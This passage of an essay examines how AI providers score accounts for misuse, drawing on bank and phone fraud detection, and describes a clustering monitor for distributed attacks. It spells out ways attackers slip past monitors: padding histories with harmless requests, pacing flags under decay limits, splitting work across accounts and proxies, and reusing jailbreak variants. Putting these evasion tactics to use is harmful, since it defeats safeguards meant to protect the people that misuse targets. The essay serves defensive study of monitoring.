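The simplest way to score an account is to count its flags and act when the count reaches a limit. Suppose a provider reviews every account with three flags, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% in the earlier example of a monitor looking for rare misuse.

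An innocent user who sends 2,000 requests will get two false flags on average, and has about a 32% chance of getting three or more. For an innocent user who sends 50 requests, the chance of three or more is about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

The busy user sent 40 times as many requests as the other and is about 17,000 times as likely to face a review. With a million innocent users of each kind, the provider would review about 320,000 of the busy ones and 20 of the others. Two thousand requests isn't a lot for someone who uses a coding agent, if the monitor checks every tool call separately.

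These figures assume that false flags occur at random, but the tester's do not. If the monitor flags 10% of the tester's harmless requests, the tester has an 89% chance of getting three or more flags in the first 50 requests.

### Weighing each flag

A better method asks how much each flag should change the provider's mind. It works with odds. If one account in 10,001 belongs to a misuser, the odds of misuse are 1 to 10,000 before the provider has seen any evidence. These are the *prior odds*. Every flag then multiplies them:

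posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of flag 1 × likelihood ratio of flag 2 × …

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance that the monitor flags a misuser's request, divided by the chance that it flags an innocent user's request. If the monitor flags 30% of misusers' requests and 0.1% of innocent users' requests, the ratio is 300.

Suppose an account has sent only two requests and the monitor flagged both. After the first flag, the odds of misuse are 300 to 10,000, a probability of about 3%. The second flag multiplies the odds by 300 again. They are now 90,000 to 10,000, or 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

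Now suppose the account belongs to a security tester. The monitor flags 10% of this person's innocent requests, so the likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. Two flags raise the odds to only 9 in 10,000, a probability of about 0.09%. The provider should therefore be a thousand times less suspicious than in the previous example, even though it sees the same two flags.

If the provider doesn't know about the tester's job, it will use 300 for everybody. It might never notice the mistake, because testers are too rare to affect the average much. The table shows what happens with 100 misusers and a million innocent users, of whom 1,000 are testers, when everyone sends two requests.

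| Kind of user | Number of users | Chance that both requests trigger a flag | Users with two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 100 | 9% | 9 |
| Security testers | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Other innocent users | 999,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Only nine of the 20 users with two flags are misusers, so the true probability that a user with two flags is a misuser is 45%, half of what the provider calculated. The testers raise the average false positive rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%, so a provider that checked its monitor on a sample of ordinary traffic would probably mistake the increase for noise.

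The formula also requires each flag to add new information. If an innocent user resends a prompt after a false refusal, the monitor will almost certainly flag it again, as it would for a malicious user. The second flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the probability of misuse stays at 3%. A system that treated the two flags as independent would raise it to 90%. Two hundred rewordings of a refused request are stronger evidence of misuse, because innocent people rarely go to that much trouble. A provider should treat that pattern as a single piece of evidence with its own likelihood ratio, instead of multiplying the ratios for 200 separate flags.

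Requests that pass without a flag also count, which is why the example specified an account with only two requests. The same monitor passes 70% of a misuser's requests and 99.9% of an innocent user's, so each clean request multiplies the odds of misuse by about 0.7. After 32 clean requests, the odds of 9 to 1 would be back at 1 to 10,000. But this assumes that misusers misbehave at a steady rate. A criminal who also uses the account for homework and recipes would look innocent far too quickly.

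An account's score depends on numbers that providers can only estimate, such as how often the monitor flags innocent people. To measure that rate, a provider needs accounts it knows to be innocent, but it mostly investigates accounts that look guilty. It would also have to review random samples of unflagged accounts, which costs money and means reading the conversations of people who have given no reason for suspicion.

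### Rates, decay, severity and occupation

A fairly easy fix for the busy user's problem is to compare the number of flags with the number of requests. Three flags in 2,000 requests is a rate of 0.15%, close to the 0.1% expected by chance, while three in 50 is 6%. Raw rates are unreliable for new accounts, since one false flag in the first ten requests gives a rate of 10%. A better method is to calculate how unlikely the number of flags would be for an innocent user who had sent that many requests. On this basis, if the limit for 50 requests is three flags, the limit for 2,000 should be 11.

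Criminals can lower their flag rate by padding their history with harmless requests. Ten flags in 100 requests is far above the innocent average, but the same ten in 10,000 requests matches it exactly, and a simple script can send the extra 9,900. A provider that uses rates therefore probably needs a separate rule for the worst violations that no amount of harmless activity can offset.

*Decay* makes old flags count for less. Suppose a flag loses half its weight every 30 days, and an innocent user sends 2,000 requests a year. Without decay, that user would collect about ten false flags in five years and would almost certainly exceed a limit of three. With decay, the user's score would average about a quarter of a flag. Giving strikes an expiry date does the same thing more crudely. Decay also suits accounts that change hands, since an old flag may be about a previous user.

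The drawback of decay is that it favors patient attackers. Someone who triggers one flag every 30 days would have a score that approaches two but never reaches three. Decay works reasonably well against someone who attacks the safeguards repeatedly over a weekend, but badly against a slow campaign, which is the kind that worries OpenAI most.

Providers can also give serious violations more weight by scoring each flag as the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. A flag with a ratio of 300 is then worth about 2.5 points and one with a ratio of 3 about 0.5. The account starts at minus 4, and a total above zero means that misuse is more likely than not. A plain strike count gives every flag the same number of points, so a request for ransomware counts the same as a borderline question about scanning.

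The "severity" of a flag can mean how strongly it points to misuse or how much harm the misuse would do, and these often differ. A virologist's question about a dangerous pathogen concerns an enormous potential harm, but it is weak evidence of bad intent because virologists routinely ask such questions. If the provider adds points for the seriousness of the subject, it treats people as suspicious because of the field they work in. It would do better to estimate the probability of misuse from the evidence, then use the seriousness of the harm to set how high that probability must be before anyone acts. A 1% chance that somebody is building a biological weapon justifies having a person read the conversation, while a 1% chance that somebody is sending spam doesn't.

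These adjustments do little for the tester, whose flags are frequent, recent and often serious. A baseline for the occupation would help, because the provider would then compare the tester with other testers. The likelihood ratio of 3 came from that comparison. A single flag is then weak evidence, and it would take 11 flagged requests in a row to raise the probability of misuse to about 95%. The provider would miss more crimes by people given a tester's baseline, unless it also checked for signs that distinguish honest testers from dishonest ones, such as whether the servers belong to the client.

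The provider would also have to know who the testers are. Users' own claims aren't proof, and not every honest tester is verified. The provider could infer a user's occupation from the account's history, but judging people more fairly this way would mean building a more detailed profile of them, and a criminal could imitate a tester's habits. Banks avoid some of this difficulty by comparing customers with their own past behaviour, which doesn't require knowing their occupations.

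## How banks compare a transaction with a customer's past

If a customer has used a card to buy groceries in Leeds for three years, a run of jewellery purchases in Miami stands out. The same purchases might look normal on a jewellery dealer's card. A bank that compares payments with a card's history assumes that the customer is honest and that the suspect is somebody else using the account, which is true of most card fraud.

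### Measuring a departure from habit

Phone companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Mobile phones broadcast their identification numbers unencrypted, so thieves could copy the numbers into other phones and make calls at the victim's expense. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) describe how they built a detector for these cloned phones from four months of call records in the New York area.

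The first approach was to classify each phone call as honest or fraudulent, and it didn't work. A call from Brooklyn is normal for a customer who lives there but strange for one who lives in Boston. Honest customers also make odd calls now and then, so any classifier that caught a useful share of the fraud raised too many false alarms. The detector therefore compared a whole day of a customer's calls with that customer's own habits.

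It began by storing a summary of each customer's habits over 30 days known to be free of fraud. One entry might be the time spent on night calls from the Bronx, with its daily average and its standard deviation, which measures how much the figure usually varies. Suppose the average is five minutes and the standard deviation is two. If the customer's phone then makes 15 minutes of such calls in one day, the detector calculates:

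departure = (today's minutes − average) / standard deviation = (15 − 5) / 2 = 5

A day with three minutes of use would score zero, because only above-average use counts. For a customer whose use normally varies by ten minutes, the same 15 minutes would score only 1, so people with erratic habits don't set off constant alarms. The final detector combined 11 weighted measures and raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold.

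Fawcett and Provost chose that threshold by cost. They estimated that a false alarm used up $5 of an analyst's time and that missed fraud cost 40 cents a minute. The general rule for such a decision is to act when:

probability of fraud > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fraud)

If a thief would make 25 minutes of calls, missing the fraud costs $10, and an alarm is worth raising once the probability of fraud exceeds one in three. The table shows how several detectors did on 5,000 days of account activity, a fifth of which contained fraud.

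| Detector | Correct decisions | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raises an alarm on every account every day | 20% | $20,000 |
| Never raises an alarm | 80% | $18,111 |
| Looks for jumps in a customer's total use | 85% | $6,938 |
| Uses rules learned from all customers' calls pooled together, adjusted to each customer's habits | 88% | $8,611 |
| Combines 11 measures of departure from habit | 91% | $5,403 |

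A detector that never raises an alarm is right 80% of the time but costs almost as much as one that always raises an alarm. The detector that looks for jumps in use makes more mistakes than the pooled rules, but its mistakes cost less. Fawcett and Provost warn that its real cost may be higher, because its false alarms annoy the company's best customers. An AI provider has the same problem if it counts flags without adjusting for how much people use the service.

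*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) reviews similar methods for payment cards. These methods produce a *suspicion score*, which is high when a payment is unusual or resembles past fraud. Bolton and Hand stress that statistics alone can rarely establish that fraud took place. A sudden spree of small electrical goods, which are easy to resell, is suspicious on almost anybody's card. Other purchases are suspicious only because of the customer's history, such as a supermarket purchase on a card the customer normally uses only for petrol.

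The bank also has to update the stored summary as the customer's habits change. But if the updates include all account activity, a thief's purchases can become part of the pattern that counts as normal. Bolton and Hand mention a proposal to leave very suspicious activity out of the updates.

### Card scoring in 2026

Card networks now do this for every payment. Visa's *Risk Essentials* advertises a profile of up to two years of account history and more than 500 attributes, evaluated in about a millisecond. According to PaymentsJournal, Visa turns these into a score from 1 to 99 and sends it to the cardholder's bank, which approves or rejects the payment. Each bank can therefore set its own rules for each score. It might approve a payment with a low score, ask the customer to confirm one with a middling score by entering a code, and decline one with a very high score.

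The best recent evidence comes from a randomised trial by the payments company Ant International. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new model that draws on the histories of the user, the card and the device. The whole process has to reach a decision within a quarter of a second. For eight weeks, the new model and two older ones scored payments without acting on them. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest included 30% of all payments that later proved bad, compared with 7% for the weakest older model. The models then made real decisions for ten weeks, each intervening in 0.5% of payments. The rate of *chargebacks*, refunds that cardholders obtain by disputing a payment, was 28% lower with the new model than with the weakest older model.

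Ant counted only disputes recorded within 11 days of the trial's end, so it will have missed some later ones. This affected all the models, so the improvement still looks real, but the best model missed 70% of the bad payments at that limit.

Most of the payments it stopped were probably legitimate too. Bolton and Hand quote an estimate from 2000 that one card payment in 1,200 was fraudulent. If that rate applied here, 1,200,000 payments would include 1,000 frauds. The model would intervene in 6,000 of those payments and catch about 298 of the frauds, so about one intervention in 20 would be correct. A bank can accept these errors because an honest customer can usually clear up the mistake in a minute or two.

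Detailed transaction histories collected to protect customers can also be used to sell to them. *CADENCE* (2026) describes how Visa trained a model called TREASURE on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next one. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the model to detect abnormal behaviour and to personalise recommendations.

### When the customer is the suspect

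In money laundering, the account holder is usually the suspect. Comparing launderers with their own past may reveal nothing, because they may have used the account for laundering since opening it. A single transaction also rarely looks criminal, but a series of them can. Bolton and Hand give the example of repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, which suggest that somebody is trying to stay below the amount at which American banks had to file a report.

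American banks have to assess the risk each customer poses. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, calls this assessment a customer risk profile, also commonly known as a risk rating. The bank considers the products the customer uses, the type of customer or business, and the places involved. If the rating is high, the bank may ask about the customer's occupation and source of wealth, and it should review the account more often. The rating stays in place between transactions until authorised staff change it. A new job, an unexplained change in activity or a police inquiry can prompt a review.

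The bank also uses what it knows about the customer to decide which transactions to expect. Nightly cash deposits make sense for a restaurant but much less for a management consultant. An AI provider could similarly ask the security tester about their work and check whether the requests fit the answer. However, criminals can get around both checks, for example by opening a restaurant to launder money or by claiming to be security testers.

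The manual, as quoted by JD Supra, says that "no specific customer type automatically presents a higher risk" of money laundering. But a bank that weighs a customer's type of business and location will still rate some honest people as risky because of traits they share with others.

How often these systems are wrong depends on what counts as an error. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false positives. That is consistent with *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 large American banks. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, police followed up on a median of 4% of the reports.

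The same banks rated about 2.36 million customers as high risk. A median of about 6% of these customers were the subject of a report that year, and police followed up on 0.3%. The institute represents large banks and wants lighter rules, and police can use a report without contacting the bank. Still, because so few of these customers were reported, a high-risk rating is very weak evidence against any one of them.

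Customers' risk ratings may soon matter more. In April 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime agency proposed a rule that would have banks give more attention to higher-risk customers and less to everyone else, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

A model can produce much better alerts when it looks for something more specific. The Singaporean bank OCBC built a model to find *money mules*, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model uses 280 features of each customer, including transactions over periods of 7 to 180 days, age, country of domicile and earlier police orders. The bank trained it on accounts that police had ordered frozen and on cases that the bank's investigators had decided. An analyst reviews every alert before the bank acts.

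Under the bank's old rules, analysts confirmed 61% of 211 alerts a month. With the new model, they confirmed 89% of 302. Confirmed mules rose from about 129 a month to about 269, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33. But analysts read an explanation of why the model raised each alert before they confirm it, which may make them more likely to agree. The figures also exclude any mules the model missed.

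### The debanking dispute

A bank can also close the account of a customer it considers too risky. Critics call this *debanking* when they think the bank had no good reason. Banks explain these closures partly by cost, since a small account with a high risk rating may cost more to monitor than it earns, and the bank can face penalties if it misses a crime. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering compliance. Banks' trade groups have also blamed pressure from regulators. American law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them, so the bank may be unable to explain a closure properly.

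Critics on the American right argue that banks have used vague ideas of risk to exclude people for their politics, religion or lawful business. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directing regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for past cases of debanking. Reputation risk is the danger that a customer will make the bank look bad.

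The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published its findings in October 2026. All nine banks it reviewed had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to refuse or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful activities, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). Some policies restricted whole industries, including coal mining and firearms. The OCC also criticised broad reputation-risk policies that lacked clear standards.

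The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, called this "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated against customers. That overstates the finding, because a policy that may have led to refusals doesn't show how many people a bank turned away, or why. A bank may also have commercial reasons to avoid financing a coal mine, which is different from closing a miner's current account.

*CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (Compliance Week, 2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is now taking action against the banks. *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* (Law360) questions whether this is within the bureau's legal authority and consistent with its promise to avoid novel legal theories.

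The OCC's complaint about unclear standards is a useful warning for AI providers, whatever the courts decide. A bank can check a fraud score against later chargebacks, but it has no similar way to check whether a customer was a "reputation risk". An AI provider's "higher-risk" tier could become just as hard to test or dispute if it isn't tied to specific conduct.

### Where AI misuse differs from card fraud

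When a bank misses a fraudulent payment, the cardholder often finds it on the statement and disputes it, and the bank can then label the payment as fraud. Labels like these come from customers who know which transactions were genuine, but they still contain some errors. In the phone data, the company and the customer agreed on the dates of the fraud and the company refunded most calls in that period, so some genuine calls were labeled as fraud.

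AI providers rarely get labels like that. Someone who loses money to a phishing email doesn't know which model wrote it, and the criminal has no reason to report it. The provider has to rely mostly on its own monitors and reviewers, which can make the same mistakes. Occasionally it gets outside confirmation, for example from a police investigation.

Money laundering is a closer comparison for AI misuse. Bolton and Hand note that it can take years to establish legally that a transfer was part of laundering, and that banks may be catching only the incompetent launderers. If so, a model trained on those cases learns what incompetent launderers do. Anthropic's study of banned accounts has a similar limitation, since it covers only the attackers the company caught.

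Losses from AI misuse are also harder to measure than losses from card fraud. A payment made with a stolen card is for a known amount, and either the bank or the merchant usually bears the loss. The harm from AI misuse mostly falls on strangers, and the provider may never hear about it. The provider also doesn't see much of the harm from false flags, such as a tester losing an afternoon of work or a client's security flaw going unfixed.

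Some kinds of AI misuse are also much rarer than card fraud. The estimate that Bolton and Hand quote implies about ten million fraudulent card payments a year, which is plenty to learn from, but nobody has even thousands of confirmed cases of AI-assisted biological attacks. Large amounts of unlabelled data can partly make up for a lack of labelled examples. In Ant's smallest test market, which had only 732 bad payments to learn from, a model pretrained on ordinary payment histories did better with a tenth of the labels than a model without that pretraining did with all of them. But a provider still needs confirmed cases to test whether its detector works.

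Personal baselines are also less reliable for AI. Many people's card spending is fairly steady, but a programmer may start a new kind of project every week. A baseline would help the tester, because scanning servers is normal for that account. It would also help a criminal who has scanned other people's servers since the first day. Fawcett and Provost could start from 30 days they knew were free of fraud, but an AI provider usually can't be sure a user's first month was innocent.

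### What AI providers could borrow

Despite these differences, AI providers could use several of the banks' methods. The most useful is probably to detect stolen accounts separately from malicious owners. Bolton and Hand make the same distinction for phone fraud. A thief adds fraudulent calls to the account's genuine ones, while a subscriber who signed up under a false identity and never meant to pay makes only fraudulent calls. Looking for a change in calling habits therefore helps to find only the thief.

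Suppose someone logs in to the tester's account from a new device at three in the morning and asks for ransomware. A model that detects account takeovers would give this a high score because the device, the hour and the request are all unusual. The provider could then pause the session and ask the user to log in again. If the login fails, the provider should warn the tester and keep the request off the tester's record. If it succeeds, theft is less likely, and the provider can assess the request as the tester's own. If the provider used a single score for both takeover and misuse, it could close the tester's account because of a thief's request.

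The fresh login is an example of a *step-up check*, an extra test that the provider applies before refusing a request. Banks use these checks because they usually stop a thief without stopping the cardholder. They work less well for intent, because the tester and the criminal will both say yes if the provider asks "Did you mean to request this exploit?" A check on intent has to ask for something that honest users can supply much more easily than criminals can. For instance, before allowing an intrusive scan, a provider could ask the user to place a code on the target server, which normally requires the owner's cooperation. A criminal who has already broken into the server could pass this check, but it would stop many others.

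Providers could also estimate what their errors cost, though much more roughly than banks can. If wrongly blocking a request costs an honest user $100 in lost work, and letting a harmful one through does $1,000 of damage on average, then under the formula for phone fraud a provider should block a request if its probability of misuse is above about 9%. If the damage is $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%. A provider that can't tell which figure is closer could justify almost any threshold. The calculation is therefore more useful for common, limited harms such as spam and payment scams than for weapons.

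For those common harms, a provider could also copy the first stage of Ant's trial and run a new score for a few weeks without acting on it. Before using the score to restrict anyone's access, the provider could then measure how often high scores were wrong through a blind review of ordinary accounts, like the one missing from Anthropic's study. It would still have to block clearly dangerous requests during the trial, so the trial would be least informative about serious misuse.

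## Finding misuse spread across several accounts

Attackers can split a harmful project across several AI accounts to make each one look ordinary, just as a money launderer can spread a large sum over twenty customers' accounts.

Suppose the criminal who wants the company's customer records uses eight accounts. Each sends one request that is three times as likely to come from a misuser as from an innocent user. Neither a request monitor nor an account score gives the provider a good reason to block any of them. If the odds of misuse start at 1 to 10,000, each account ends up at 3 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.03%. If one account had sent all eight requests, and each request had added new information, the odds would be 6,561 to 10,000, a probability of about 40%.

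The provider can't add up the evidence from just any eight accounts, though. Among a million innocent users, many thousands will have sent one equally suspicious request, and any eight of them would also reach 40%. The total is meaningful only if the provider has a good reason to think the eight accounts are working together.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes collecting the relevant evidence from many conversations into one bundle for a detector. The method groups conversations by user ID, so it could help detect someone who starts a new chat for each step of a harmful task, but not someone who also switches accounts.

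### How investigators connected accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on its dating apps. Within two weeks, these fake people had talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

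Investigators can sometimes link accounts by the similarity of their requests. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, using a custom program that requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Unrelated users are very unlikely to choose the same batch by chance, so the match is strong evidence of a link. Anthropic expected the operator to return with new accounts and built detectors for the same behaviour.

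In another case, the accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic connected them to an Iranian opposition group, the MEK, partly because they used a shared AI agent and followed the same playbook.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a similar example. People used several ChatGPT accounts to write social media comments about the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader. The comments appeared on the same set of Facebook pages, and a Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate instructions that seemed to be for a colleague in Pakistan. The users' locations alone would have made them seem unrelated, because they were probably in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan.

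A campaign can also use several of a provider's products. OpenAI found a romance scam run through a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. If the company had kept its chat and API investigations separate, each would have covered only part of the scam.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the provider. OpenAI found that one prompt had produced seven tweets, six of which then appeared on six different X accounts. OpenAI started another investigation after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found an operation in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI.

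Some links between accounts are weaker than others. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts that had a fairly specific connection: they drafted emails for the same supposed consulting firm in Hong Kong. It also noted that the users wrote in Simplified Chinese, worked mostly during business hours in mainland China and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. These clues help show where somebody is, but a huge number of innocent people share them.

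Network evidence can be equally ambiguous. In a set of three Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic found that accounts in two of them used the same commercial VPN exit, the point where a VPN's traffic joins the public internet. Many unrelated customers can share an exit, so a shared exit is weak evidence by itself. It was stronger evidence here because the accounts were also doing similar work for Chinese security agencies.

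Even a correct link between accounts can attribute activity to the wrong person. Anthropic traced one account's logins to proxies, or intermediary servers, that it also associated with a banned account farm. A reseller was using the account to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used it to draft a grant application for poxvirus research. A score for that account would have been based on all their requests combined.

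The largest campaigns involve *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba did this without permission through thousands of fraudulent accounts, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because several companies used the same proxy services. Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to identify the accounts behind such services, then tries to work out which organisation is responsible.

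These cases show that investigators can connect accounts in several ways, but not how reliably they do it. Both companies chose notable successes for their reports, and neither published how many accounts it linked by mistake or how many campaigns it missed.

### A monitor that groups similar requests

A human investigation is too slow to stop a request before the model answers it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to find campaigns in real time.

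It starts with a standard request-level monitor, a language model that gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

The system then turns the request and its conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares the embedding with the centres of its clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from all users. If the nearest centre is close enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the centre moves slightly towards it. Otherwise, the conversation starts a new cluster. Comparing a request with the centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

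Each cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates, in order of their scores. The system calls a second language model if the new request is fairly suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright. It also calls the second model if the cluster has gathered enough evidence, which it checks by adding up the cluster's *k* highest scores:

score 1 + score 2 + … + score *k* > threshold

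At least *k* earlier conversations must also score above a minimum, so one very suspicious conversation can't trigger this check alone. Suppose *k* is 5, the threshold is 2 and the minimum score is 0.4. Five conversations that each score 0.45 add up to 2.25 and trigger a review, even though the standard monitor would have allowed each one.

The second model receives the new request along with the most suspicious conversations from the cluster. It decides whether they form a coordinated attack, and the system allows or refuses the request accordingly. Brown and colleagues instructed the model to give similar evidence from several sessions much more weight than repetition within one session. They also told it not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities or bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws.

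The second model is slow, but the system rarely needs it. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

### Results in simulated traffic

To test the system, Brown and colleagues used AI agents to attack practice targets from security competitions, with each attack split across separate conversations. They hid 50 of these attacks among harmless conversations from coding agents and web tasks, and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. The standard monitor they used for comparison ran on the same language model.

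For recall, a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. A false positive is a harmless conversation in which the monitor refused something.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
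| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The benefit for honest users is clearest at the stricter settings. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, the standard monitor would refuse something in about 2,450 of the harmless conversations, and the monitor with clusters in about 1,170. That is less than half as many, but still more than four for every harmful conversation in the test.

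The system also detected attacks about 30% earlier, measured by the number of steps the attacker had taken. Part of this gain comes from catching more campaigns, because the researchers counted a missed campaign as detected at the end.

The advantage over the standard monitor shrank as harmless traffic grew, likely in part because more harmless requests ended up in the same clusters as the attack. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain at the scale of ChatGPT or Claude.

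The test also provides little evidence about security testers. Most of the harmless traffic was ordinary coding and web work. The researchers' policy also forbade every competition-style exploit, although people also use these exercises to learn. In their instructions to the second model, the researchers acknowledge that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. Brown and colleagues were surprised to find that the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different user IDs. A score kept for each account would have restarted at zero with each new ID.

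### Judging a pattern without scoring each user

This design suggests that a provider can use history without scoring individual users, because the evidence builds up in clusters of similar requests. If the system refuses the security tester's exploit request on Tuesday because it resembles an attack, the tester's tax question on Wednesday will still get a normal answer because it goes to a different cluster.

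However, the system needs a lot of private text. Its clusters store users' suspicious conversations, and the second model reads some of them when it judges another user's request. The tester's conversations are more likely than most to be stored, and they may describe a client's unfixed security flaws. A provider couldn't run this version for customers whose contracts forbid it to keep prompts.

The system can also refuse an innocent person because of what strangers did. If the tester runs the same scan every week and a criminal campaign starts using similar scans, the system may refuse a scan it allowed last week, even though nothing about the tester has changed. The tester would find the refusal hard to dispute because the evidence is other people's conversations, which the provider can't reveal.

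How long this lasts depends on the cluster's memory. In an earlier version, ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long and caused many false positives. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and giving the second model only the most suspicious examples. A time limit might also help, for the same reason that old strikes should count for less.

The way the system labels its evidence could also cause errors. Each stored conversation comes with a session ID, but the second model's instructions don't mention an account ID. If the tester has five similar sessions in a week, the model could mistake them for five separate sources that confirm each other. Adding an account code would fix this, but would also make the evidence easier to trace back to a person.

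A provider could easily turn such a system into account scoring by giving a strike to every account in a suspicious cluster. The claim that the system creates no reputations therefore depends on what the provider does with the results. I expect the claim to be mostly true if the provider only refuses the current request and deletes old evidence promptly.

 

### Linking accounts by content, payment, device or network

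Brown and colleagues' system links requests by content alone. Providers can also compare payment details, devices and network addresses, and each type of evidence can connect innocent people.

| Shared evidence | Why it is useful | Innocent people who may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar requests | Works even when the accounts have nothing else in common | Classmates with the same homework, or users of a popular template |
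| Payment card | Few strangers pay with the same card | Relatives, colleagues, or the victim of a card thief |
| Device | Can connect a new account to an old one | People who use the same school or library computer |
| Network address | Available before the user has sent a single prompt | Everyone in an office, or customers of the same VPN or mobile network |

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how well a monitor could detect coordinated accounts from content alone. The study added 50 simulated accounts, working together to distil a model, to real chat logs. In 17 weeks of data set aside for the final test, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none.

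These campaigns were unusually easy to notice because the simulated accounts made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. At a large provider, the share would usually be much smaller than that.

The monitor also couldn't identify why a group was asking similar questions. Khilar simulated harmless groups running a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts, as a customer comparing AI models might. These groups triggered one version of the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

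Content works much better when combined with other evidence. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might identify from payment or network records, the monitor found 96% to 100% of all the accounts involved. This is a best case, since the test assumed a known campaign size and ideal thresholds.

Payment and device records can be more specific than content, but theft makes them misleading. If a criminal pays for ten accounts with a stolen card, the card connects its owner to all ten. Anthropic notes that stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account, also help attackers hide, because the activity appears to come from the keys' legitimate owner.

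Network addresses are often the least specific sign that accounts are linked. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, explains that hundreds or even thousands of people can share one IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Mobile and broadband companies often have customers share addresses because they don't have enough of them, and the customers usually don't know.

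Giotsas and Fayed studied traffic handled by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. They found that websites limited requests from IP addresses shared by many people three times as often as requests from other addresses. Yet on average, a smaller share of the traffic from shared addresses seemed to come from bots (7%, compared with 13.1%). Websites probably limited shared addresses more often because many people using one address look like one person making far too many requests.

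### Guilt by association

Suppose a criminal runs five accounts from an address that 1,000 innocent users share. If the provider treats every account at that address as the criminal's, it will be right about five of 1,005, or 0.5%. Now suppose all five accounts also use an unusual script that only one innocent user in 10,000 uses. On average, 0.1 innocent users would match both the address and the script, so about 98% of the provider's matches would be correct.

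This calculation assumes that innocent people at the same address are no more likely than anyone else to use the same script. That is often false in an office. If the tester works for a consultancy with 20 staff, they may all share a network, a company card and a set of scripts, and spend the week attacking the same client's servers. These links correctly suggest that the staff are working together, but they don't show whether the client gave permission.

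The same problem can arise with schools. If a teacher gives 30 students the same hacking exercise, the provider may get 30 similar requests in one evening from one network. A system like Brown and colleagues' could treat each student's requests as evidence that the others have bad intentions, when they are only doing the same homework.

The risk also differs between countries. Giotsas and Fayed found that address sharing is especially common in Africa and parts of Asia, partly because North America and Europe received most of the available addresses decades ago. A provider that gives every shared address the same weight will therefore wrongly link more unrelated users in poorer countries. It could reduce this bias by estimating how many people use each address and giving less weight to crowded ones. This seems feasible, since Cloudflare has built a classifier that identifies such addresses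 with 98% accuracy.

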